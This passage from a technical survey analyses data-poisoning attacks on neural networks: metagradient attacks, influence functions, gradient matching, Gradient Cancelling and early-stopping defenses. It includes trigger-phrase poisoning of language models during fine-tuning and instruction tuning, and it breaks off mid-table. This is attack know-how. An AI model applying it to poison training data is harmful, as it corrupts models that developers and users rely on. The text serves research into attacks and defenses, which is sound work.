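
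### Measuring and restoring metasmoothness

In optimization, a function is smooth if its gradient changes slowly from point to point. If the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers the function by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2β. Engstrom and colleagues call a training routine *metasmooth* if the trained model responds in this gradual way to changes in the training data or settings.

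They test this without computing any metagradients. For the poisoning experiments, they chose 1,000 training images and a random pattern v of pixel changes. They then trained the same network three times with the same random choices: on the original images, with the pattern added at strength h, and with it added at strength 2h. Call the resulting weights $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$. The score is

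$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\; \text{sign}\big(\theta_h - \theta_0\big)_i\; \text{sign}\big(\theta_{2h} - \theta_h\big)_i, \qquad d_i = \big|\theta_{2h} - \theta_0\big|_i .$$

The two signs for each weight match if the second increase in strength moves the weight in the same direction as the first. The factor $d_i$ gives more influence to weights that move further overall. A score of 1 means every weight keeps moving in the same direction. If training were so chaotic that the three results were unrelated, the score would average zero.

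Standard training routines scored poorly. Engstrom and colleagues raised the score for ResNet-9, a small residual network, by making it wider and scaling down its final output. They also moved batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, from after each activation function to before it, and replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighboring values, so a tiny change in the input can switch which value it passes on, while an average changes gradually.

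The smoothest routines were still close to the best accuracy, and they were much easier to attack. When Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to raise the validation loss, the metasmoothness score strongly predicted how far they could raise it. This is a problem for any comparison of horizons on a standard network. A long unroll may fail there because the victim's training is irregular, even if a short horizon misses most of a poison's lasting effect.

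### An attack through the whole run

Engstrom and colleagues used these methods to lower the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They set aside 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for the attacker's validation loss and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images. Each poison started as an ordinary image, and the attacker then repeated these steps:

1. Shuffle the training set, draw new initial weights and train a surrogate from start to finish with the current poisons.
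2. Measure its loss on a batch of validation images and use REPLAY to compute the metagradient with respect to the poisons.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises this loss, using only the sign of the metagradient, and clip the result to a valid image. The labels change as well and must remain valid probabilities.

Poisoning 2.5% of the training set lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. Under the same limits, the best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The 14-point drop was more than five times the percentage of data poisoned, while earlier attacks on deep networks had rarely caused a drop even as large as the share of data they altered.

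The paper describes training as 12 epochs long, but its list of settings gives 18. With batches of 250 images, the victim trains for 1,920 or 2,880 steps. Either number is far above MetaPoison's horizon of 2 steps, but also much smaller than the 80,000 steps for which a MetaPoison victim trains.

An attacker can choose a metasmooth surrogate but usually can't make the victim use one. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added the finished poisons to the training set of a standard, non-metasmooth version of the network. The poisons still did serious damage, cutting accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. This 10.2-point drop was about 70% of the drop on the metasmooth version.

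### How much of the damage comes from the horizon

The 14-point drop shows that an attacker can use a full-run gradient against networks with fresh initial weights, which answers the main worry raised by the replication of back-gradient poisoning. Engstrom and colleagues drew new initial weights and a new data order for every update, so the poisons had to work across many runs. MetaPoison averages over 24 surrogates at each update, whereas this attack uses one surrogate per update and changes it between updates. In both attacks, the variety of runs probably affects overfitting more than the number of steps in each run.

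It is unknown how much of the damage would remain with a horizon of two steps. The comparison with Gradient Cancelling doesn't answer this, because that attack doesn't unroll training. The natural control would be to run the same attack on the same smooth network, with the same limits and the same amount of computation, but with K set to 2, 20 and 200.

MetaPoison can't replace that control. It did less damage when it tried to lower overall accuracy, but its poisons kept their correct labels and could differ only slightly from the original images. The attacker here could turn a poison into any valid image with any label. Allowing larger changes can make an attack much stronger at any horizon. It could also affect how much the horizon matters, because an attacker who can change pixels freely has more ways to push the weights in flat directions.

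The goals also differ. A loss averaged over many validation images depends on the network's general behavior, while a targeted attack needs to change one prediction. The benefit of a long horizon could be larger or smaller for the first goal than for the second.

Engstrom and colleagues sometimes differentiate through only part of the run. When they used metagradients to select training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they estimated each example's value by the effect of adding it to the batch at step 2,800 of 3,125. They chose that step because it gave high metasmoothness, and it meant the gradient passed through only about the last 325 steps. Their selection improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method improved on using all the data, so a horizon of a tenth of the run was enough for a large gain, at least for choosing examples. This method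 is a form of backward truncation because it measures the loss at the end of training, so it avoids MetaPoison's problem of measuring the loss too early.

### Horizons of 1, 8 and 96 steps

Researchers have since differentiated through complete runs for other purposes. The attack on regression models in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* unrolls every training step it simulates. In robotics and other areas where a model learns by imitation, *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate how much each recorded demonstration contributes to the finished model's performance.

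Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) compare horizons directly in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. They trained one language model, the generator, to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that a second model, GPT-2, would change as they wished when it trained on the paraphrases. One goal was to draw the number 67 in a block of 42 of GPT-2's output weights, where each weight's increase or decrease during training served as a black or white pixel. Another was to shrink the output weights. The generator's reward for each paraphrase was a metagradient, which measured how much counting that paraphrase more heavily in training would help reach the goal.

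Thrush and colleagues computed the metagradients through 1, 8 or 96 training steps, and tested every generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps. They found only a weak correlation between the horizon and the result. Longer horizons generally made the results more stable as the generator trained, and only the 96-step horizon produced a perfect image of the number, on the second attempt. The first attempt had come close, so they trained the generator again on a different sample of articles. The need for a second attempt makes the perfect image weaker evidence for the long horizon.

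The choice of optimizer in the unrolled steps made a clearer difference. Generators trained with metagradients through Adam steps succeeded, but those trained through plain gradient descent failed, even though Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates with it. The two optimizers give different metagradients even with a single step. With plain gradient descent, the metagradient compares the direction in which an example pushes the weights with the direction that serves the goal. Adam rescales each weight's update, which changes how much each example contributes. If an attacker doesn't know the victim's optimizer, guessing wrong could therefore weaken the attack more than a short horizon would.

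For larger target models, Thrush and colleagues had the computing resources for only one training step. This was still enough to make the generator paraphrase in a different language or produce a particular string of characters, although its prompts mentioned neither goal.

Short horizons probably look better in this comparison than they would in a poisoning attack. As in dataset distillation, the synthetic examples made up all of the training data, so there were no clean examples to undo their effect. The runs also lasted only 96 steps, which left little time for slow movement in flat directions to build up. The advantage of a full horizon could be much larger in a run of 80,000 steps.

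## Attacks that estimate the final effect without unrolling

An attacker can estimate how poisons will affect the trained model without simulating training. Some attacks solve an equation that holds once training has finished, and others compare gradients at one fixed set of weights. Both approaches avoid the memory and time that a long unroll requires, but they still assume a training length for the victim, which can be longer or shorter than the real one.

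### Influence functions

When training has settled at a minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the attacker changes a pixel slightly, the minimum moves to wherever the gradient is zero again, and this condition determines how far it moves. Let H be the curvature matrix at the minimum, also called the Hessian, and let M describe how the training gradient changes with the poisons' pixels. Differentiating the condition gives $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dX_p} + M = 0$, so the metagradient is

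$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{dX_p} = -\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1} M .$$

Implicit differentiation estimates a training example's final effect without unrolling, and this estimate is called the example's *influence function*. The formula uses only the final weights, so the attacker doesn't have to store earlier training states. Its horizon is infinite because it gives the effect that would remain if training on the changed data continued indefinitely.

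The assumption suits simple models. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers whose regularized training loss has a single minimum. One of their three attacks uses influence functions. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, even though the defender discarded unusual-looking examples before training. Such filtering had stopped every earlier attack they tried, because those attacks did not account for it. The influence attack was too slow for large datasets and sometimes got stuck in local minima.

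Deep networks fit the assumption poorly, partly because training stops before a poison has had its full effect. The table shows how far a constant push of size 1 moves a weight at a learning rate of 0.1, as in the two-weight example.

| Curvature | After 2 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 80,000 steps | Full inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
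| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 99.5 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.20 | 100 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |

A two-step attacker gives too little weight to the flat directions. In the bottom row, an attacker who uses the full inverse gives too much, overestimating the movement by a factor of 125. That attacker may give up useful movement in other directions for a shift that the victim never completes.

H has no inverse where the curvature is zero, so Vicol and colleagues choose the smallest response that satisfies the equation, which means no movement in flat directions. The estimated movement is therefore a million when the curvature is one millionth and zero when the curvature is zero, but a victim that trains for 80,000 steps would move about 8,000 in both cases.

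*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) reports that singular Hessians also make the calculation computationally demanding and unstable in practice. In one of its experiments, inner training had not converged after 100 steps, judging by the loss and gradient, so the equation behind the formula did not yet hold. These problems may help explain why EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, predicted the results of retraining much less accurately than exact metagradients did in Ilyas and Engstrom's test.

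### Truncation and damping

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so an attacker can't invert it directly. One alternative is the Neumann series,

$$H^{-1} = \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^j .$$

The matrix $I - \alpha H$ is the step matrix J at the minimum, so each further term carries a push through one more training step. The sum of the first K terms therefore equals the result of unrolling K training steps from the minimum. The attacker can reuse the final weights for every term instead of storing K different states, as *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) points out. But the series converges only if the step size is small enough and every curvature is positive, and a finite sum is accurate only for large K.

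Short sums behave like the damped inverse in Grosse's slides, $(H + \eta I)^{-1}$ with η = 1/(αK). Vicol and colleagues explain this damping by showing that it gives the exact gradient for a different victim, one whose training loss includes the penalty

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2 .$$

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls the weights toward the original minimum. With two terms and a learning rate of 0.1, the spring's stiffness is 5, which is 500 times the curvature of the flat direction in the two-weight example. The attacker therefore plans for a victim whose weights can hardly move in flat directions, although the real victim's weights can move in those directions.

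We can also use the relation to convert damping into a horizon. Attackers often add damping to make a singular Hessian invertible. At a learning rate of 0.1, a damping of 1 corresponds to a horizon of only ten steps. An attack that uses influence functions can therefore have a short-horizon bias even though its formula describes fully converged training.

This relation is exact only in special cases. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so unrolling K steps matches the K-term series from any starting point. For a neural network, the two match only if the unroll starts at a stationary point, where the training gradient is zero. MetaPoison's surrogates are early in training, so the damping formula is only a rough guide to its bias.

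An attacker can lengthen the horizon with little extra computation by using conjugate gradients, a faster iterative method, to solve for the inverse. Shaban and colleagues compare this method with truncated backpropagation using the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. After K iterations, the error is of order $(1 - 1/\kappa)^K$ for truncated backpropagation and $(1 - 1/\sqrt{\kappa})^K$ for conjugate gradients. With curvatures from 0.01 to 10, κ is 1,000, and reducing the factor to 5% takes about 93 iterations with conjugate gradients and about 3,000 with truncated backpropagation. This advantage also depends on positive curvature and a converged surrogate.

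### Total-gradient attacks

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) used the inverse-Hessian gradient to attack the overall accuracy of neural networks. It treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training. The attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), alternates between updating the attacker and training the surrogate. The attacker trains a second network to produce the poisons, rather than adjusting each one separately, and can generate tens of thousands at once.

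TGDA lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 percentage points with three poisons for every 100 clean images. The total gradient accounts for the victim's response as if the surrogate had converged, but the surrogate has had only a limited number of steps to adapt since the poisons last changed.

Alternating updates can also make the poisons depend on the surrogate's history. In a dataset distillation test on MNIST with ten synthetic images, Vicol and colleagues trained a model while updating the images, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on the original data. A model trained from scratch on the final images reached only 17.1%. When they restarted the model before every update to the images, it reached 89.1%. TGDA's 5.5-point drop was measured on a retrained victim, so some of its effect survives retraining, but poisons that rely on the surrogate's history could lose much of theirs.

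### Gradient matching

The attack in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) imitates the effect of adding the target bird to the training set with the label "dog". Training on that example would push the weights along the negative gradient of the adversarial loss. The attacker can't add the bird, but can alter pictures of dogs so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction.

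Let θ be the weights of a surrogate trained on clean data, and let $g_p(\theta)$ be the average training gradient of the poisons. Gradient matching adjusts the poisons' pixels to maximize the cosine similarity between $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ and $g_p(\theta)$. Geiping and colleagues match directions because gradient lengths vary greatly over training. The surrogate stays fixed throughout crafting.

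This is close to a look-ahead of one step. If the victim takes a step of size α on the poisons, the adversarial loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta - \alpha\, g_p(\theta)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \cdot g_p(\theta).$$

A larger dot product means a larger drop after one step. Gradient matching maximizes the same product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. This objective contains no step matrix J, so it doesn't account for how later training changes the push.

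A one-step objective can still work if every step of training helps the attacker. Geiping and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss falls at each step if the victim's full training gradient has positive cosine similarity with the adversarial gradient and the learning rate is small enough. If the similarity also eventually stays above a fixed positive value, the gradient of the adversarial loss tends to zero. This doesn't guarantee that the victim predicts the wrong label, because the loss could level off before the prediction changes.

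The strongest assumption, as they acknowledge, is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, even though the attack aligns them at only one set of weights. They checked this by measuring the average cosine between the gradients in each epoch for a poisoned and a clean ResNet-18. Both cosines were positive early in training. The poisoned network's stayed positive, but the clean network's turned negative, so ordinary training was working against the wrong label. The one-step alignment evidently carried over to weights the attacker had never used.

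This explains how a greedy attack can succeed, but it doesn't show that the attack is the strongest possible. The two-step push in the two-weight example also improves the payoff at every step, yet it falls well short of the best possible payoff.

### The comparison with MetaPoison

Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with three other attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set. They used ten target images and trained eight new victim models for each. The other attacks included feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, a later version of feature collision that surrounds the target's internal representation with those of the poisons. The table gives success rates with standard errors.

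| Attack | Six-layer network, pixel limit 32 | ResNet-18, pixel limit 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.3% (±9.4) | 90.0% (±3.9) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.8% (±7.7) | 3.8% (±3.6) |
| Feature collision | 52.5% (±12.9) | 1.3% (±1.2) |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% (±11.0) | 42.5% (±8.3) |

Gradient matching beats MetaPoison by about 50 percentage points on both networks, too large a gap to be due to chance, even though it looks only one step ahead instead of two. In MetaPoison's sweep, looking one step ahead was clearly worse than looking two steps ahead. The two attacks differ in several other ways, so the comparison does not rule out the short horizon as a cause of MetaPoison's weaker results.

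Data augmentation is probably the most important factor. The victims in this comparison randomly crop, shift and flip their training images. Gradient matching applies similar changes to the poisons during crafting and differentiates through them, so the poisons still work after the victim's augmentation. In a separate test with the same budget and a pixel limit of 16, augmenting the poisons during crafting raised gradient matching's success against such victims from 32.5% to 91.3%. Without this step, gradient matching did no better than MetaPoison's 42.5% on ResNet-18, given the standard errors. If MetaPoison crafted its poisons without augmentation, that alone could account for most of the gap.

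The results for the six-layer network also suggest that the crafting procedure matters a lot. Geiping and colleagues ran Bullseye Polytope and feature collision with the same surrogate, augmentation and restarts as gradient matching. Neither attack looks ahead at any training steps, and both were designed for victims that fine-tune a pretrained network. Yet Bullseye Polytope's success rate on the six-layer network was more than double MetaPoison's. On ResNet-18, both attacks almost always failed, so the crafting procedure was not enough without a suitable objective.

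Gradient matching also benefits from crafting eight sets of poisons from different random starting points, with 250 pixel updates each, and keeping the set with the best alignment. For 500 poisons, this passes a million images through the surrogate, the same number as in 20 epochs of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison needs the equivalent of about 8,900 epochs. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, they estimate that MetaPoison takes over 500 GPU-days and gradient matching less than four GPU-hours.

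Another difference is that gradient matching measures the adversarial gradient on a fully trained network, while MetaPoison's surrogates come from the first part of training. This may matter more than the number of steps an attack looks ahead, as it did in the character-recognition experiment by Shaban and colleagues.

The comparison is good evidence that an attacker could improve greatly on MetaPoison without a longer horizon. But it only covers horizons of one and two steps, so it doesn't show how much 1,000 steps would add. An experiment to isolate the effect of the horizon would keep gradient matching's trained surrogate, augmentation and restarts, and replace only its objective with one computed by unrolling 2, 20 or 200 steps.

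This missing evidence matters for at least one defense. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) craft poisons against a network while it trains, using five gradient-matching updates per batch, and teach it to label both the poisons and their targets correctly. They report that the defense withstands adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about it. But of the attacks they describe testing, MetaPoison looks the furthest ahead, at two steps. Poisons crafted with a long horizon might push the weights in directions that this training did not prepare the network for.

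### Gradient Cancelling

Another way to avoid predicting the victim's response is to choose the final model first. Koh and colleagues did this for linear classifiers. They looked for "decoy parameters", weights with high test error but low training error, and then for poisons that would make training end at those weights. Because the final weights are fixed, the attacker doesn't have to work out the victim's response again every time the poisons change.

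Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the idea to neural networks with Gradient Cancelling. They usually obtain the bad model by taking a clean one and changing its weights directly to raise its loss. At these target weights w, let $g_c$ be the average training gradient of the clean data, $g_p$ that of the poisons, and q the number of poisons per clean example. The attack adjusts the poisons to minimize

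$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,g_c(w) + q\, g_p(w)\,\big\|^2 .$$

If the combined gradient of the clean and poisoned data reaches zero at the parameters w, the poisons exactly cancel the clean data's gradient, and w is a stationary point of training. The attacker never needs to train a surrogate on the poisons.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. TGDA lowered it by 5.5 points, and a version of gradient matching adapted to target overall accuracy lowered it by 6.0. These results support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that earlier attacks were under-optimized.

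However, a victim that starts from random weights may not arrive at w. The attack controls the gradient only at w, and a deep network has many stationary points, so the victim may settle at another one first. A zero gradient also does not guarantee stability, because w could be a saddle point, which training moves away from in some directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, a small displacement from w in a direction with curvature −0.01 grows by 0.1% per step and is about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. Lu and colleagues note that one could add curvature or stability requirements to their definition of a reachable model. If the training loss is convex, this problem disappears because every stationary point is a minimum.

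Imperfect cancellation raises a problem much like short-horizon bias. If the loss is quadratic and a small gradient r remains at w in a direction of positive curvature h, training settles at a distance r/h from w. A remaining gradient of 0.01 therefore shifts the weight by 0.01 where the curvature is 1, but by 1 where the curvature is 0.01. The objective penalizes both errors equally, although the error in the flatter direction moves the victim a hundred times further from the intended model.

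The attacker may also have too few poisons to cancel the gradient at all. For logistic regression, a poison can pull against the target weights only up to a limit, with $w \cdot g_p$ never below about −0.28. Cancellation therefore requires

$$q \;\ge\; \frac{w \cdot g_c(w)}{0.28}.$$

Lu and colleagues derive similar necessary conditions for networks. For the ResNet-18 target, they estimate the threshold at 1.29 poisons per clean image, and a more conservative estimate is about a quarter of that. The experiment used 0.03 poisons per image, far below both, so the target weights were not a stationary point. The 13.7-point drop must have come from a model with different weights. Aiming at a bad model can evidently do damage even when the victim can't reach it, but the theory doesn't predict how much.

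The attack's success also depends on the choice of target. Halving all the weights of a logistic regression model leaves its predicted labels unchanged but makes it less confident, which lowers the threshold. On MNIST with three poisons per 100 clean images, halving the weights increased the accuracy drop from 23 to 44 points.

Two choices in these experiments could make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. Lu and colleagues retrained the victims from scratch but used the same random seed for every attack, so the results don't show how much the damage varies with the initial weights. They also let poisons take values outside the range of real images. Clipping the poisons to that range roughly halved the damage to logistic regression on MNIST and reduced the damage to a convolutional network from 9.6 to 5.9 points. This partly supports Engstrom and colleagues' explanation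 of why the attack did poorly in their own tests, which allowed only valid images.

The table sets out the assumptions and costs of these methods.

| Method | Assumed horizon | What it ignores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with the full inverse | Unlimited training, ending at a minimum | When the victim stops, and which minimum it reaches | Training to convergence and solving equations with the Hessian |
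| Influence functions with K terms or damping η | About K, or 1/(αη), steps around the final weights | Most slow movement where curvature is well below 1/(αK), or η | About K products with the Hessian per update |
| Total-gradient attack | Unlimited training from the surrogate's current weights | That the surrogate has not converged, and that the victim starts afresh | Solving equations with the Hessian while training the surrogate |
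| Gradient matching | About one step from a trained surrogate | How later steps change the push | Training a surrogate and differentiating the poisons' gradients |
| Gradient Cancelling | None, since training is already at the chosen weights | Whether the victim gets there and stays there | Finding a bad model that the available poisons can reach |

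## Short-horizon poisons and early stopping

If the victim stops training early, the poisons have fewer steps to take effect. Many developers already do a mild form of this by keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy on validation images. A more cautious defender could stop before validation accuracy peaks and accept a less accurate model.

Early stopping reduces the training length T, bringing it closer to the attacker's horizon K. A two-step attack should therefore lose less from its short horizon against a victim that stops early, as it did in the two-weight example. To find out whether it still loses much, an evaluator would craft some poisons with K = 2 and others with K equal to the stopping step, then test both on victims that stop at that step. Showing that two-step poisons do less damage after 10 epochs than after 200 wouldn't establish that the short horizon is responsible,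 because poisons crafted in other ways may also need more training to take effect.

Even a victim that stops early may train for much longer than the attacker's horizon. A MetaPoison victim that stops after 50 epochs instead of 200 has trained for 20,000 steps, which is 10,000 times that horizon.

### How quickly small pushes add up

In MetaPoison, poisons work through many small pushes that accumulate, which the argument that a short horizon suits early stopping does not account for. If the pushes are equally large, how fast they accumulate depends on r, the fraction of the accumulated movement that survives from one exposure to the next. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, r is practically zero for a curvature of 1, 0.67 for 0.01 and 0.996 for 0.0001. The table shows how much of the movement reached after 200 epochs is already present if training stops earlier.

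| Training stops after | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 100% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 5 epochs | 100% | 86% | 4% |
| 50 epochs | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Early stopping hardly affects poisons that work through steep directions, because they reach full strength almost at once, but those that work through very flat directions lose two-thirds of their effect if the victim stops at epoch 50. A two-step attacker doesn't seek flat directions, but the poisons may push the weights along them anyway. If two-step poisons do act slowly, an attacker who unrolled training up to the stopping step might find faster ones.

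### MetaPoison's victims over 80,000 steps

Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20 networks on clean data, 72 on data that was 0.5% poisoned and 72 on data that was 5% poisoned, all for 80,000 steps. They recorded the adversarial loss on one target bird image throughout training.

The three groups started at about the same loss. On clean data, the loss rose to about +12 and leveled off as the networks learned to recognize the bird. With 5% of the data poisoned, it fell to about −6, where the network classifies the bird as a dog. With 0.5% poisoned, it fell slightly and then hovered around zero, so the attack worked on some networks and not on others.

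The starting loss was apparently only a little above zero, so most of the final gap of 18 comes from the clean networks learning the right answer. Stopping very early could prevent a confident wrong answer, but the victim would probably be unsure about this bird even without any poisons.

The validation accuracy curve looked the same in all three groups, leveling off at about 80% after about 20,000 steps. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy could therefore come from almost anywhere in the last 60,000 steps.

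It is less clear how far the groups had separated by step 20,000. Huang and colleagues don't say when the separation happened, and the loss on a single image fluctuates too much to give more than a rough time. Training accuracy reached its maximum at about the same time as validation accuracy. Once a network fits its training images, their gradients shrink and the poisons affect training less, which suggests that much of the separation had probably happened by then. However, Huang and colleagues also plotted the network's internal representation of the target at epochs 0, 12, 50 and 199 of one successful attack with only 50 poisons. They describe a steady movement toward the poisons' class that continued to the end of training.

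If most of the separation happens in the first 20,000 steps, stopping when validation accuracy levels off would leave the attack largely intact, and only an earlier stop would help. All of these were two-step poisons, so the curves can't show whether a longer horizon would have made the groups separate sooner.

### Slow poisons that nobody unrolled

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence about early stopping. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) crafted poisons by unrolling a single training step, fewer than MetaPoison unrolls. One of their attacks aimed to make a sentiment classifier for movie reviews label as positive any text containing a chosen trigger phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film.

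Their crafting method otherwise resembles MetaPoison's and also uses several clean surrogates stopped at different epochs. Text can't change by small amounts the way pixels can, so the attacker replaces one word or word fragment at a time, using the gradient to choose each replacement, until no part of the trigger phrase is left. With 50 of these poisons in a training set of 67,439 examples, the model labeled 49% of negative test sentences containing the film's title as positive.

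Wallace and colleagues stopped training those victims when validation accuracy peaked, so one-step poisons can survive ordinary early stopping. When they looked at stopping even sooner, they found that the attack's success grew gradually over the epochs, while validation accuracy rose much faster and then mostly leveled off. They concluded that a defender can get moderate protection by giving up some accuracy. They added that a defender who can't see the attack has no good way to decide how early to stop.

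However, the success curve behind this conclusion comes from a different attack, whose poisons are hand-written sentences containing the trigger phrase. Nobody unrolled any training to make them, so a short horizon can't explain why they act slowly. The curve also doesn't show whether the effect of the one-step poisons would have built up faster or more slowly.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, found a similar delay in a much larger model. They fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights on about 500 examples from each of ten classification datasets, plus 100 poisons. To make the poisons, they searched for negative texts that mentioned "James Bond" many times and labeled them positive. They tested the model on thirteen other classification tasks. After ten epochs, it misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned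 James Bond. After two epochs, it misclassified only 21.4%, but its validation accuracy was also 4.5% lower.

Wan and colleagues explain that the poisons are outliers, which a model takes longer to learn than ordinary examples. Their filtering results support this. After two epochs, they could remove half of the poisons by discarding the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss. After six epochs, the model had learned the poisons about as well as everything else, and they had to discard 53.2% of the examples to remove half of the poisons, which is no better than discarding at random.

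This attack still involves some short-horizon reasoning. Wan and colleagues derived their search rule by working out which examples would produce the largest gradient on the trigger phrase's weight in a simple linear classifier, and that gradient determines only the next training step. Wallace and colleagues' hand-written poisons are a clearer example of a delay with no look-ahead.

Backdoor attacks with a fixed trigger can also become more effective with longer training. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), the trigger was a small L-shaped pattern stamped onto images, and the victim used a form of regularization that weakens the backdoor. Extending training from 90 to 450 epochs raised training accuracy but also made the backdoor more effective.

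The delay doesn't occur in every attack. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons the written reasoning that a language model learns from, attack success and benchmark scores rose together and leveled off around the third or fourth epoch. Stopping earlier to limit the attack would also have lost useful learning. How fast a poison acts therefore depends partly on how different it is from the rest of the training data.

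No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the success of poisons crafted by unrolling epoch by epoch. The language experiments show that poisons can act slowly without truncation, so a delayed effect in MetaPoison's victim models wouldn't by itself be evidence of short-horizon bias.

### Different horizons against victims that stop early

An attack on overall accuracy comes closer to the comparison that the question requires. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, designed a way for data owners to make their images useless for training. Their attack avoids unrolling by using a result about extremely wide neural networks, whose average predictions during training follow a formula. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the predictions on new images are

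$$f(t) = \Theta_{\text{new}}\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta\,t}\big)\,Y .$$

Here Y holds the training labels, Θ measures how similar the training images are to each other as the network processes them, and $\Theta_{\text{new}}$ measures how similar the new images are to the training images. The attacker chooses t and changes the training images to make these predictions as wrong as possible. The attacker can therefore plan for one step or for unlimited training without storing any training states.

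By step t, the network has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of a label pattern that is an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ, so it learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. An attacker who chooses a small t plans mainly around the patterns the network learns quickly, much like the two-step attacker in the two-weight example.

Yuan and Wu crafted poisons with six values of t and tested them on finite-width networks trained with early stopping. The attacker altered every training image. The table gives the victims' test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, for fully connected networks (FC) and convolutional networks (CNN). Lower accuracy is better for the attacker. The ImageNet task has only two classes, so guessing would score about 50%.

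| Attacker's t | MNIST, FC | MNIST, CNN | CIFAR-10, FC | CIFAR-10, CNN | ImageNet, FC | ImageNet, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 96.3 | 99.5 | 49.6 | 78.1 | 91.6 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 23.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 17.6 | 35.0 | 40.5 | 72.4 | 79.8 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 15.6 | 32.6 | 42.3 | 85.4 | 77.0 |
| 512 | 1.2 | 19.3 | 26.0 | 47.6 | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| 4,096 | 5.8 | 21.3 | 20.6 | 48.2 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
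| Unlimited | 88.9 | 30.9 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 91.2 | 89.6 |

Attacks planned for unlimited training were the weakest in all six cases, as expected if those poisons rely on slow learning that a victim never completes. The failure could also be partly numerical, because the formula for unlimited training divides by every eigenvalue of Θ, including the tiny ones.

Planning for one step was never the best choice, but it was often close. On CIFAR-10, it came within one percentage point of the best result for the convolutional network. For the fully connected network, it lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, while planning for 4,096 steps lowered it by 28.9. So even when the victim stops early, a very short horizon can reduce the attack's damage by more than half or hardly at all, depending on the network.

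These figures don't carry over directly to MetaPoison. Every t in the formula counts from an untrained network, whereas MetaPoison looks ahead from surrogates at many stages of training. The formula also assumes that the network's measure of similarity stays fixed during training, which is only approximately true of real networks. The figures also come from a setup with no clean images to undo the poisons' effect, as in dataset distillation.

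*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) found that several newer attacks outperform this one. That matters little here, because we are comparing different values of t within the same attack. An evaluator could make a similar comparison for MetaPoison with little extra work by saving several checkpoints from each victim in the test proposed earlier for defense evaluators.

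### Peak test accuracy

Researchers who poison whole datasets usually report the victim's accuracy at the end of training. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla et al., 2022) argues that this makes some poisons look much stronger than they are. The paper proposes reporting *peak test accuracy*, the victim's highest accuracy on clean test images at any epoch. If a network reaches 60% at epoch 8 and then falls to 10%, a victim with good validation data can keep the model from epoch 8.

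They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each of 25 poisons. The table shows five of them.

| Poison | Peak test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
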